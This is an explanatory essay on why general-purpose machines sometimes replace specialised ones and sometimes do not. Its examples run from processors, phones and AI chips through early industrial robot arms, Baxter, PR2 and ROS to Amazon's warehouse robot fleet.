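Calculator makers used to design special chips for their products. In 1971 Intel instead supplied the company Busicom with a general processor, the 4004, and a program that made it work as a calculator. The computer engineer Gordon Bell (2008), in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, uses this as an example of a general chip doing a special chip's job. The Busicom calculator was still a separate device with its own keys, so at first only the chip inside was general. Later, personal computers and phones could run calculator programs too.

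Dedicated word processors, computers sold only for typing and editing documents, disappeared more completely. Bell wrote that "generality always wins" because a computer made for one function is almost certain to lose to a general one that improves faster. He estimated that manufacturing cost falls 10 to 15 percent each time the total number produced doubles. If factories have made one million word processors and 64 million personal computers, the personal computer is six doublings ahead. If the two machines started at the same cost, the personal computer now costs between 38 and 53 percent as much to make. It can also do everything else a computer does.

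Thompson and Spanuth describe a similar feedback between sales and research. Processor sales funded better processors, which attracted more buyers. By one estimate they cite, processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971.

### The phone and the camera

In 2008 Bell expected the phone, personal organiser, camera, music player, web browser, satellite navigator and wallet to merge into one small device. Camera sales show how thoroughly this happened. Worldwide shipments by Japanese manufacturers, which include nearly all the major brands, fell from 121.46 million in 2010 to 7.87 million in 2023, according to industry figures in PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026). PetaPixel's *Japanese Government Says the Digital Camera Industry Is In Recovery* (2026) reports that Japan's economy ministry blames smartphones for the industry's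 long struggle.

Phones affected some types of camera more than others. Statista reports that shipments of cameras with built-in lenses, the type casual photographers used to buy, fell by more than 98 percent over the same period, from almost 109 million to 1.7 million. Shipments of cameras with interchangeable lenses, calculated by subtracting these figures from the totals, fell by only about half, from roughly 12.5 million to 6.2 million.

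A phone has to be thin, so its lens and sensor are small and collect little light. Software makes up for much of this, and most people find the pictures good enough. Specialised cameras have survived mainly where the size of their parts matters. Photographing a bird across a lake, for example, still requires a large lens. Total camera shipments have recovered slightly, to 9.44 million in 2025, and Digital Camera World (2026) reports 4.35 million for the first half of 2026.

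### Many kinds of general computer

Computers also became more varied. Bell's law holds that roughly every decade a new, cheaper class of computer appears, with its own software, network and user interface, and a new industry grows around it. The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell* lists mainframes in the 1960s, minicomputers in the 1970s, personal computers in the 1980s and smartphones in the 2010s, among others. Older classes often disappear when a cheaper one becomes good enough. Personal computers, for example, replaced nearly all the professional workstations that dozens of companies had begun building in the 1980s.

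All these machines are universal in Turing's sense, but people still buy several. A data centre is too big to carry, and few people want to write a long report on a phone. In 2008 Bell expected computers in 2010 to cost from under $100 to around $100 million. The industry agreed on how a computer should work but not on its size or shape. Robots could likewise have similar computers and software inside very different bodies.

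Like electric motors, many processors also sit inside products that nobody thinks of as computers. Bell describes simple processors with fewer than 50,000 transistors, at a time when the most advanced chips had over a billion. A manufacturer could put one on a cheap chip with memory, a radio or sensors, and use it to run a single product. In 2006 alone, manufacturers made two billion processors designed by one company, ARM. That is about as many as there were personal computers in use worldwide when Thompson and Spanuth wrote, although many of the ARM processors went into phones.

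### The return of specialised chips

General processors have to do many kinds of calculation reasonably well, so they do none as fast as possible. A graphics processor (GPU), first made to draw images, takes about a third as many steps per second as a general processor but does about a hundred times as many calculations in each step. It is slower when each calculation depends on the one before, but much faster when a job splits into many similar pieces that can run at once, as most of the work of training a neural network does. In 2017 the GPU maker Nvidia estimated that its chips trained one well-known network more than 35 times as fast as a general processor.

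Specialised chips nonetheless remained rare for decades, and Thompson and Spanuth explain why with a model of a buyer's choice. The buyer can get a specialised chip now and keep it, or buy a series of general processors that improve every year. If the specialised chip starts out *s* times as fast and general processors improve by a fraction *r* each year, the general processors catch up after

ln *s* / ln(1 + *r*) years.

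General processors improved by 48 percent a year at their peak, but by 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Designing an advanced specialised chip and setting up its production cost about $80 million in 2018, and the buyers have to cover that before a better general processor arrives. The table combines the formula's catch-up times with Thompson and Spanuth's estimates of how many chips a company must make for the investment to pay off.

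| Head start of the specialised chip | Yearly improvement of general processors | Years until they catch up | Chips needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 48% | 1.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 times as fast | 8% | 9 | 81,000 |
| 100 times as fast | 48% | 12 | 83,000 |
| 100 times as fast | 8% | 60 | 15,000 |

During the fast years, a specialised chip twice as fast as a general processor would be obsolete in less than two years. When progress slowed, specialisation became worthwhile for many more uses. Thompson and Spanuth expected the slowdown to reverse the feedback between sales and research. Slower improvement would give people less reason to replace their computers, and the lost sales would make further improvement harder to finance. Users with large, suitable workloads would move to specialised chips and keep getting rapid gains. Others would have to rely on slowly improving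 general processors, either because their calculations don't suit specialised hardware, as with databases, or because too few people need the same chip.

The part of this forecast about specialisation has held up very well. NVIDIA took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent, but also reports that every major cloud company now designs its own AI chips. Google's are called TPUs, and *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) notes that the eighth generation is the first to come in different configurations for different work, such as training models and running them in real time.

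Small customers have also done better than they might have. Thompson and Spanuth suggested that cloud companies could pay for specialised chips and rent them to users who could not afford their own. Google's parent company now has nearly 100 customers for its TPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026), and Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips more widely.

Specialisation has not slowed computing for AI. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity in AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of that growth comes from buying more chips, so the figure doesn't measure how fast each chip improved. It also doesn't measure progress for the users Thompson and Spanuth thought would be left behind.

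AI chips are specialised for certain types of calculation but have many uses. The same GPU can run a chatbot, an image generator or a robot's policy, because all three rely on similar arithmetic. Nvidia advertises its newest system as "the most versatile and advanced computing platform ever built". Whether AI chips count as a win for specialists therefore depends on whether one classifies them by the calculations they do or by their uses.

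### Why bodies are harder to combine

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, says in *On the Horizon* (2026) that robotics "has followed a similar trend to that of computers", moving from devices that do one task to devices that can do many. The comparison works well for a robot's controller, which is itself a computer. With enough speed and memory, the same processor could run the control policy of a welding arm or a humanoid.

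It works much less well for the rest of the robot. A computer running at a tenth of the speed still gets the same answer eventually, but an arm that can lift five kilograms will never lift fifty, however long it takes. More computation won't help a robot with a short reach get to the top shelf either. Slowness is also a more serious problem for a robot, because it can't pause halfway through catching a falling glass. A computer can usually pause in the middle of a calculation, although one that controls brakes has the same difficulty as the robot. Turing deliberately left physical abilities out of his test. It used typed messages because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

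A defender of the general-purpose robot could reply that people get round the same limits with tools. Someone who can't reach a shelf fetches a ladder, and someone who can't lift a pallet drives a forklift. A robot with good enough hands could do the same, so its range might be almost as wide as ours. But somebody would still have to buy the specialised machine, just as a household whose robot loads the dishwasher still has to buy the dishwasher.

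Phones are a more useful comparison than computers alone because a phone did combine physical parts. Its expensive parts, such as the screen, battery, processor and network connection, serve every function. Adding a camera or a satellite receiver takes one small, cheap component, and a music player needs little more than storage and a program. Switching between functions takes a tap, so changeovers add almost nothing when we apply the household motor's break-even rule to phones. A phone can also give directions and play music at the same time.

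All of these functions process information, which takes very little energy. The phone has not replaced the hair dryer, which needs far more. A typical phone battery stores about 15 watt-hours, which would run a 1,500-watt dryer for 36 seconds.

A general-purpose robot meets some of the conditions that helped the phone succeed. Its arms, motors, cameras, battery and computer are expensive, so it makes sense to use the same ones for every task. It can switch software quickly, although it should wash its hands between cleaning a toilet and preparing food. Doing two things at once is harder, because a single task can occupy both hands.

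A general-purpose robot most clearly fails the condition that new abilities should be small and cheap to add. A stronger hand is usually heavier, so the arm needs stronger motors, and the body needs a bigger battery and sturdier legs or a wider base. Adding strength for one job therefore makes the robot more expensive and more dangerous in all its other jobs, whereas adding a camera to a phone doesn't make its calls worse. GAO also reports that force sensors in the joints and pressure sensors on the hands are still expensive or largely ineffective at helping robots with jobs that need great force or a gentle touch.

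GAO suggests that developers could simplify movement over rough ground by "abandoning the design template of the human body", since two rigid legs can need very complex software. Its example is GOAT, an experimental robot that turns into a ball to roll downhill and changes back to drive on flat ground or climb. GOAT's shape handles some of what software would otherwise have to control. GOAT can cross varied terrain, but it has no hands, and GAO says that shape-changing robots face substantial technical problems before people can use them widely.

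The history of chips offers some support for RethinkX's forecast that general-purpose humanoids will come first and specialised robots will return later. If general robots improved as quickly as processors once did, a company might hesitate to buy a specialised machine that a better general one would soon overtake. But this argument is weaker for robots than for chips. A specialised chip's speed is fixed when it is bought, whereas much of the recent progress in robotics has come from AI software, which the owner of a specialised robot can often install too.

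## Factory arms, PR2 and Baxter: general robots before the learning era

In December 1954 the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable machine that would pick things up in one place and put them down in another. In the patent, *Programmed article transfer*, he called it "a more or less general purpose machine" and compared what it would do for lifting and carrying with what business machines did for office work. He suggested the term "Universal automation, or Unimation". According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *The Invention of the Industrial Robot*, the first industrial robot, the Unimate, took its name from the same two words.

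### A general design with one job

In the 1950s, factories had two main ways to move an article from one machine to the next. A worker could move it by hand or with a crane and switch to other work at once, but the company had to pay wages. Or the company could build a machine driven by cams, shaped wheels that push a lever as they turn. The outline of the cam fixes the movement, so a new movement needs a new cam. Devol wrote that the cost limited such machines to specific tasks with large volumes. Numerical control was addressing the same problem in metal cutting at about that time.

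Devol's machine stored its movements as magnetic marks on a drum. To teach it a job, an operator steered the gripper to each point in turn, and the machine recorded a code for its position there, along with any instruction to open or close the gripper. To repeat the job, it moved until the code from its position sensor matched the next code on the drum, slowing before each stop to avoid overshooting. Each new job needed a new recording. Operators who train robots by teleoperation today also steer them through the task, but a learned policy can respond to what its cameras see, whereas Devol's machine returned to the recorded positions even if the object it was handling had been moved.

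Devol expected generality to benefit both manufacturers and customers. A manufacturer could build one machine in large numbers for many kinds of customer, and a customer could keep several in stock and switch them between jobs. In the early years, manufacturers benefited much more.

Devol was unsure how to use his invention until he met the engineer Joseph Engelberger at a cocktail party in 1956. They visited 15 car factories and about 20 other plants to find out what manufacturers needed (Wallén, *The history of the industrial robot*, 2008). General Motors installed the first Unimate on an assembly line at its plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961 (The Henry Ford, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*). It unloaded a die-casting press, which forces molten metal into a mould. Devol's obituary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2011) describes it lifting and stacking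 the parts while they were still hot. Engelberger looked for tasks that harmed people, partly because he expected manufacturers to resist robots (Smithsonian magazine, *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*).

General Motors expected the robot to last 18 months and wanted it to pay for itself in that time. The two men's company, Unimation, sold it for $18,000, or $1,000 a month, although it had cost $65,000 to make. Unimation accepted the loss to have a working example to show other buyers. Ford's technical director, Del Harder, then said Ford was interested in 2,000 robots. According to Wallén, Harder copied Unimation's specification and sent it to other companies, many of which started making robots too.

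The Trenton robot did one task. Later Unimates moved workpieces and welded car bodies, according to Gasparetto and Scalera's *From the Unimate to the Delta robot*. The design was therefore general, even though a particular robot might do the same job for years. Software was one reason robots kept the same job. They write that each robot of the late 1960s and 1970s had software for a specific application, and that moving the robot to a different task meant substantially modifying its control system.

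### Arms for flat, fast and heavy work

Robot makers kept promising generality in their product names. The American company AMF named its 1962 robot the Versatran, from "versatile transfer". In 1978 Unimation and General Motors released the PUMA, or Programmable Universal Machine for Assembly. Meanwhile, engineers were developing arms that could do fewer tasks but did them better.

The most general of the common designs has six joints in a chain. The German company KUKA introduced its first robot, the Famulus, in 1973, and AllAboutLean's *KUKA FAMULUS Turns 50* (2023) calls it the first articulated robot with six axes, a layout that is now probably the most common. Three of the joints mostly position the wrist, and the other three mostly set the tool's angle. Welding requires both, because the torch has to follow a seam while pointing into it. In 1974 the Swedish company ASEA, now part of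 ABB, released an electric arm that could follow a continuous path instead of jumping between points, and factories used it widely for welding. The drawback of a chain is that each motor has to move everything beyond it, including the motors further along.

Many jobs don't need all six joints. Hiroshi Makino of Yamanashi University in Japan developed the Selective Compliance Assembly Robot Arm (SCARA) for putting small parts together, at a time when Japanese manufacturers were moving from long runs of a few products to short runs of many. *Development of the SCARA* (Makino, 2014) dates the first prototype to 1978 and the first commercial versions to 1981. *Research and Development of Selective Compliance Assembly Robot Arm (1st Report)* (Furuya and Makino, 1980) describes two links that swing around parallel vertical axes, like a person's arm sweeping over a tabletop. The arm gives easily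 when pushed sideways but barely moves when pushed up or down, which is what "selective compliance" means.

If the arm is pushing a pin into a hole with a bevelled rim and arrives a fraction of a millimetre off centre, the rim pushes the pin sideways, the arm gives, and the pin slides in. An arm that was stiff in every direction might jam or bend the pin, and one that was soft in every direction could not push it in. The SCARA's simple structure also made it cheap and fast, but the standard design cannot tip a part onto its side. According to robogaku.jp, companies used SCARAs to mount components on circuit boards, test mobile phones and carry masks around clean rooms. The arm's range of movements is narrow but useful for making many different products.

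The delta robot takes speed further. Reymond Clavel's team at the Swiss university EPFL invented it in 1985 to handle small, light objects such as chocolates, according to EPFL's *Reymond Clavel receives Joseph F. Engelberger Robotics Award*. Three arms hang from a frame and meet at a small platform that holds the gripper. The lower half of each arm is a parallelogram made of thin rods. Opposite sides of a parallelogram stay parallel as it leans, so the three parallelograms together stop the platform from tilting. Bonev explains in *Delta Parallel Robot* that the motors stay on the frame, so they move only the light rods, the platform and the chocolate. Industrial versions reach accelerations of 12 *g*, twelve times the acceleration of a falling object.

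If a gripper speeds up at a constant rate *a* for the first half of a move of length *d* and brakes equally hard for the second half, the move takes

2√(*d*/*a*).

Moving 30 centimetres takes 0.35 seconds at 1 *g* but 0.10 seconds at 12 *g*. Lifting, gripping and letting go add time. ABB's delta robot of 1999 made about 150 picks a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds. It lifted at most one kilogram, and typical delta robots worked in a space a metre across and 20 centimetres high. Outside packaging, one company used a larger version to hold a 20-kilogram microscope over patients during surgery, and others built drilling and milling machines on the same principle.

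Palletisers stack boxes and sacks on pallets. ASME's *How Many Axes Does Your Robot Need?* lists this as typical work for four-axis arms, whose mounting plate always stays parallel to the ground. In ABB Review (1998), two ABB employees describe the company's IRB 640, which has four driven axes instead of the usual six. Levers keep its gripper level without motors. It could lift 160 kilograms and complete up to 1,200 cycles an hour. ABB wanted a cheaper robot for food and drink companies, whose workers earned about half as much as car workers. At those wages a robot saved less money, so buyers would pay less for one.

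The IRB 640 had a specialised body, but ABB built it mainly from components of its six-axis IRB 6400 and gave it the same controller and programming language as its other robots. ABB could therefore reuse the expensive engineering and change the joints, without having to choose between a general product and a separate machine for every customer. The resulting bodies vary widely, and Assembly Magazine describes some robots big enough to carry engine blocks and others small enough to fit on a dinner plate.

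### Five million "multipurpose" robots

Factories had a record 5 million robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China accounted for 59 percent of the new robots. Electronics makers there bought 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). Together they bought about 72 percent of China's total, so the customers are fairly varied even if each robot does a narrow range of work.

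The total of 5 million is an estimate. For every country except Japan, the federation assumes that robots last twelve years and adds up the installations from that period (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). A pilot study in 2000 suggested that they might last closer to fifteen years, which would make the true number higher, but some cheap newer robots may last less than five years, which would lower it.

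Müller's definition of an industrial robot requires it to be "multipurpose", which means only that an owner can adapt it to a different application *with* physical alteration. A robot whose movements can be changed without physical alteration is *reprogrammable*. The definition also leaves out the end effector. An arm that welds today still counts as multipurpose if it needs a new tool, new sensors and a month of engineering before it can pack boxes. A general-purpose robot in the sense that humanoid makers intend would need few or no such changes.

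### The gripper and the rest of the bill

Factories have mostly settled on a fairly general arm fitted with a specialised tool. The most common robot hand is a *parallel-jaw gripper*, whose two fingers move together and apart. Engineers developed it in the mid-1960s, and it has changed little since. Brooks notes that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are the other common choice, especially for packages. Brooks argues that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

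Simple grippers also lead companies to change what the robot handles. Brooks describes soft shipping packages and suction cups evolving together, because suction is the quickest way to pick up a soft package. A general hand would make such changes less necessary, but companies that have already made them have less reason to buy one.

The gripper is only part of integration. For its palletiser, ABB also supplied conveyors for incoming products and finished pallets, racks for empty pallets and the sheets that go between layers, and protective fencing. Somebody had to measure where each piece stood, calibrate the tools and program the robot to communicate with the other equipment. ABB's software let a person with ordinary computer skills design a new stacking pattern without stopping the robot, but moving the arm to a completely different job would have meant redoing much of the other work.

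Integration often costs more than the arm, and this limits how much an owner can save by reusing one. Suppose an arm costs *c*, fitting it to each job costs *i*, and a factory has *n* jobs one after another. Buying a new arm each time costs *n*(*c* + *i*). Reusing the same arm saves (*n* − 1)*c*, just as sharing a household motor did, so the share of the total that it saves is

(*n* − 1)*c* / *n*(*c* + *i*).

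This is always less than *c*/(*c* + *i*). With invented prices of $25,000 for the arm and $75,000 for integration, reuse always saves less than a quarter of the cost. The table shows the cost of four jobs at that price and at a much lower one.

| Integration cost per job | New arm for each job | One arm reused | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $400,000 | $325,000 | 19% |
| $5,000 | $120,000 | $45,000 | 63% |

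Both rows use the same arm, but reusing it saves a much larger share of the total cost when integration is cheap. Reuse may save even less than the table suggests, because an owner can sell an arm they no longer need. ABB said its palletising system kept about 65 percent of its value after three years, though ABB was selling it. Custom fixtures and programs are usually worth little to anyone else. In the first row, halving the arm's price would cut the cost of a single job by 12.5 percent, while halving the integration cost would cut it by 37.5 percent.

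### Baxter

Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008, and its first robot, Baxter, was meant to remove much of the cost of integration. Baxter went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000. It had two arms, a torso on a fixed pedestal, and a screen that displayed a pair of eyes. Rethink intended it to work beside people without a safety fence. To teach it a job, a worker held its wrist, moved the arm to the object and then to the destination, and pressed buttons to confirm. Devol had proposed a similar teaching method in 1954, but Baxter also had cameras in its wrists, so it could look for an object that was not exactly where the worker had shown it.

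Baxter's joints had springs between the motors and the parts of the arm they moved. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, so the robot could detect contact by measuring the stretch. The springs also softened collisions with people. But a springy arm wobbles and sags, and Baxter's hand could stop several millimetres from its target. An error that size hardly matters when putting a bottle into a box but matters a lot when putting a component into a circuit board. A SCARA flexes only in the directions that help the part slide in, whereas Baxter flexed in every direction. The springs made Baxter safer and easier to install but unsuitable for much of the work factories wanted done.

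In 2015 Rethink introduced Sawyer, a more precise robot with only one arm. Brooks calls both models humanoids and says the company sold thousands of them to factories around the world. Those sales were too few to sustain the company. For example, 3,000 robots at $25,000 each would have brought in $75 million over six years to pay for research, manufacturing and support. Rethink closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through.

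Several things went wrong at once, so it is hard to say how much Baxter's generality contributed to its failure. Other companies, including Universal Robots of Denmark, sold more precise arms that could also work near people. A buyer who needed one arm for one job had little use for a second arm and a torso. But Baxter also lacked today's learned policies, which can use camera images to correct an inaccurate arm as it moves. Precision was still a weakness of learned robots in 2025, when Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson guessed from videos that they worked to within one to three centimetres.

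### PR2 and the software that outlived it

Two years before Baxter, the Californian research company Willow Garage released a more ambitious general robot, the PR2. It had a wheeled base, a height-adjustable torso, a head with several cameras, and two seven-jointed arms, each with a parallel-jaw gripper. Willow Garage lent eleven to research groups in 2010 and sold others for about $400,000 each.

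In the same year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a PR2 to pick up and fold towels it had never seen. Each towel took about 25 minutes. If a $400,000 robot works 2,000 hours a year for five years, it costs $40 an hour before repairs and electricity, or almost $17 per towel. The PR2 had enough joints to fold towels, and a person steering it could have done the job much faster. The extra time went to perception and planning, which is why people now building general robots hope that better AI will make a similar body worth buying. Willow Garage closed in early 2014.

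The PR2's software lasted longer. It is called ROS, short for Robot Operating System, although it runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. ROS divides a robot's software into separate programs that exchange messages in standard formats. Each program publishes its messages on a named channel, and any other program can subscribe to that channel.

When a robot fetches a cup, for example, one program reads the camera and publishes the images. A second subscribes to the images, finds the cup and publishes its position. A third plans a path for the arm and publishes a list of joint angles, and a fourth turns those angles into commands for the motors. The second program works with any camera whose images arrive in the standard format, so if the owner replaces the camera, only the first program has to change.

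The planner does need to know about the robot's body, and it gets this information from a description file. The file lists the rigid parts, with their shapes and masses, and the joints between them, with the direction and limits of each. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂ and joint angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. Its hand is at

*x* = *l*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *l*₂ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

*y* = *l*₁ sin *θ*₁ + *l*₂ sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂).

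If the links are 40 and 30 centimetres long and the angles are 0° and 90°, the hand is 40 centimetres along and 30 up. With two 50-centimetre links, the same angles put it 50 along and 50 up. The planner uses the same equations for both arms and reads the lengths from the file. A real arm has more joints and moves in three dimensions, but the principle is the same.

Shared formats save a great deal of work. Running 30 programs on 20 robots takes 600 adaptations if engineers have to adapt each program to each robot, but only 50 if they adapt each program and each robot once to the common formats. The real saving is smaller, since programs usually need some tuning on a new robot, but it explains why a laboratory with a completely different machine would want software written for the PR2. ROS was also free, and anyone could modify it.

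A description file can't make up for a robot's physical limits. If a cup is out of reach, the planner won't find a path to it, and a program that grasps the cup by its handle won't work on an arm with a suction gripper. ROS made it easy to share drivers, maps and path planners, but the skill of handling a particular object usually worked with only one kind of hand. Researchers now hope to share some of those skills too, by training one model on data from many robots.

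In 2012 people from Willow Garage helped set up a separate foundation to look after ROS, so its development continued after the company closed. By then ROS was running on wheeled robots, drones and research arms that had little in common with the PR2, and another group had begun adapting it for industrial arms from companies such as ABB. Rethink also used ROS, and sold a research version of Baxter that university laboratories could program through it.

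## Amazon's warehouse robots: a fleet of specialised machines

In 2012, two years after Willow Garage released the PR2, Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots had no arms. A Kiva robot drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a person. Amazon paid $775 million for the company, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Amazon now has more than a million robots, and most still move things from place to place.

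### Bringing the shelves to the worker

Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that spent several hundred million dollars on highly automated warehouses and never made money on its orders. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how a large conventional warehouse handles an order for two books. Fetching only those two would take too much walking, so the company saves up several hours of orders and gives each worker a batch from one zone. Two pickers each collect one of the books, along with items for other customers. A third worker feeds the mixed items into a sorting machine, which is needed mainly to separate the batches back into individual orders, and a fourth packs the order.

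In Kiva's system, a worker stands at a station on the edge of the floor and fills whole orders alone. Software assigns each order to a station, preferably one whose other orders include the same products. It then chooses a *pod*, a movable set of shelves about a metre square, by weighing how far away it is against how many of the needed products it holds. A low robot, the *drive unit*, slides under the pod, lifts it and carries it along a planned path across a grid to the station, where it turns the pod so that the right side faces the worker. A laser pointer marks the product, and the worker scans it and puts it in the customer's box. The robot then takes the pod to a storage space, near the stations if its products are popular and at the back of the room if they sell slowly.

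A short queue of robots brings the worker a new pod every six seconds, enough for 600 picks an hour. At a Staples warehouse in Pennsylvania, workers using the Kiva system filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyors. All three authors worked for Kiva, but Staples more than quadrupled the size of its system within about three months, which suggests it was also pleased with the results.

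If a robot's whole trip takes *T* seconds and the worker needs a new pod every *p* seconds, each station needs *T*/*p* robots. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day with two products in each. At 500 picks an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds, it needs 25 stations working sixteen hours a day. They allow 200 robots, or eight per station, so each trip can take just under a minute. The bookseller would need 25 people at a time instead of 75, saving $2 million a year at a wage of $10 an hour.

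The robots achieve this without solving the problems that made the PR2 take 25 minutes to fold a towel. The floor is a known grid, the software tracks every pod, and a person recognises and grasps the items. Kiva rearranged the building to suit its robots, much as factory owners rearranged theirs once they had electric motors. A robot that walked to fixed shelves as well as a person does would have saved wages, but it would still have had to make the same trips. When a drive unit breaks down, the others carry on, whereas a broken conveyor can stop everyone who depends on it.

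### A machine for each job

Amazon began developing its own drive unit two years after it bought Kiva. The resulting robot, Hercules, carries about 567 kilograms, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, from the Chinese robotics publication 具身志 (2026). It has half as many parts as its predecessor and is about 20 centimetres high, down from 30, which leaves more room for stock above it.

Drive units can't pick up individual items, so Amazon added robotic arms. Robin uses suction to lift packages one at a time out of a pile on a conveyor. It has to choose which package to take first, and a large one gives the suction cups more surface and clears more space. Amazon trained a model on records of real picks to predict how likely each possible grasp is to succeed. This raised the success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent, eliminating almost a fifth of the failures.

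Sparrow handles individual products, which vary much more than packages do. One of its jobs is to combine the products left in several part-empty containers, so that fewer containers go back into storage. It uses a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, so engineers have to write fewer rules for particular products.

Proteus moves carts in areas where people work, so it can't rely on an empty floor as the drive units do. CP24 (2026) reports that it works at 25 American sites, only around the loading docks, and moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms. In June 2026 Amazon announced a version that can go anywhere in a warehouse and takes typed instructions in ordinary language, though its job will still be to move things. The company was still testing this version in its laboratories and planned to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

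Vulcan reaches into the pods. Workers climb a ladder to reach the top compartment, which is about 2.4 metres up. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that Vulcan combines cameras with force sensors so it can push products aside in a crowded compartment without crushing them. Fortune (2025) reported that Vulcan was working at only a couple of sites and handled only the top and bottom shelves, while people did the rest.

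Between January and March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to pick a product, or 90.9 percent, according to 具身志. Amazon also passed about 19.4 percent of requests to people because the software couldn't plan the pick. If those requests are separate from the 5,157 attempts, Vulcan completed about 73 percent of the picks Amazon assigned to it.

When Vulcan can't complete a pick, a drive unit must take the pod to a person. If each of these picks needs its own trip, 1,000 requests would lead to about 267 extra trips, which tie up robots and crowd the floor. A picking arm therefore has to be more reliable here than it would where somebody nearby could finish the job.

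In October 2026 Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told the technology site Ars Technica that most of the company's robots transport things and only several thousand are arms that grasp. Even 10,000 arms would be less than 1 percent of the fleet. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and use Vulcan more widely in 2027. For now the fleet is less varied than its list of names suggests. It is much better evidence for one excellent specialised machine than for dozens.

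### Shared traffic control

The drive units share maps, traffic control and a set of models called DeepFleet, which Amazon trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes the floor as a network of positions joined by permitted moves. Each robot has a position, a direction and a destination, and may be carrying a load. At every step it drives forward, turns, loads, unloads or waits. The models learn to predict what the robots will do next from what they have just done. By feeding each prediction back in, the models can simulate the whole floor for the next 60 seconds.

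The researchers compared four designs on seven days of records from seven floors that they had left out of the training data. The best design overall predicts each robot's next action from its own recent history, the 30 nearest robots, and nearby objects and floor positions. After 60-second simulations, its predicted paths differed from the real ones by 8.7 metres on average, even after the researchers corrected for timing. Its forecasts of congestion were much better. The paper measures congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way:

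(*t*_total − *t*_free) / *t*_total,

where *t*_total is the actual travel time and *t*_free is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If the trips take 100 seconds but would take 80 with no interference, the share is 20 percent. The best model's error was 3.4 percent of the true value, so in this example it would predict between 19.3 and 20.7 percent. A design that treated the floor as an image had an error of 187 percent, and its simulated robots jumped long distances from one second to the next.

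Amazon says DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. The paper's comparison tests prediction, so it doesn't confirm or contradict that figure. In the bookseller example, if robots spent their whole trip travelling, a 10 percent cut in travel time would let 180 of them do the work of 200. The real saving would be smaller because robots also queue at the stations and wait for the worker.

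DeepFleet covers two types of floor. On storage floors, robots carry pods, and on sorting floors they carry single packages and tip them down chutes with a small conveyor belt. The two types of robot are about the same size and move in the same ways, so the embodiment gap between them is very small. DeepFleet's list of actions doesn't include closing a gripper or pressing gently. Picking arms can use the same stock records as the drive units, and perhaps the same software for recognising products, but a model of Robin's suction grasps is of little use to an arm that has to reach into a crowded compartment by touch.

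### Productivity and injuries

In June 2025 Amazon delivered its millionth robot, to a warehouse in Japan. By then robots were helping with about 75 percent of its deliveries worldwide, according to The Independent's *Amazon Optimus Prime! Bezos’ company nears having more AI robot workers*. That figure includes any delivery in which a robot did some of the work, so it is a poor measure of how much labour robots replaced. Amazon still employed more than 1.5 million people.

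Amazon opened its most automated type of warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024. It uses eight kinds of robotic system, which Amazon estimates will improve productivity by 25 percent at such sites. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected orders to move through 25 percent faster and costs to fall by about 25 percent. The site also needs 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff. BTW Media points out that independent comparisons are scarce because Amazon is both the developer and the main customer of the robots.

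A 2025 study by outside researchers in the *ILR Review* found 40 percent fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) reports. It also found 77 percent more non-severe injuries, which IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) also reports. Both results make sense if robots take over heavy lifting and climbing while the remaining people repeat the same few movements all day. Other differences between the warehouses may explain part of the results. But a system that brings a new pod every six seconds leaves workers little time to rest, and savings calculated from picks per hour don't include the cost of injuries such as strained shoulders.

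### Blue Jay and Digit

Amazon has also tried to combine jobs in one machine. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a group of coordinated arms that could pick products, put them away and gather them into orders at one station instead of three. According to Amazon's article *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Blue Jay could handle about 75 percent of the types of item Amazon stores. Simulation and experience with earlier robots had cut development to just over a year, compared with three or more years for Robin and Sparrow.

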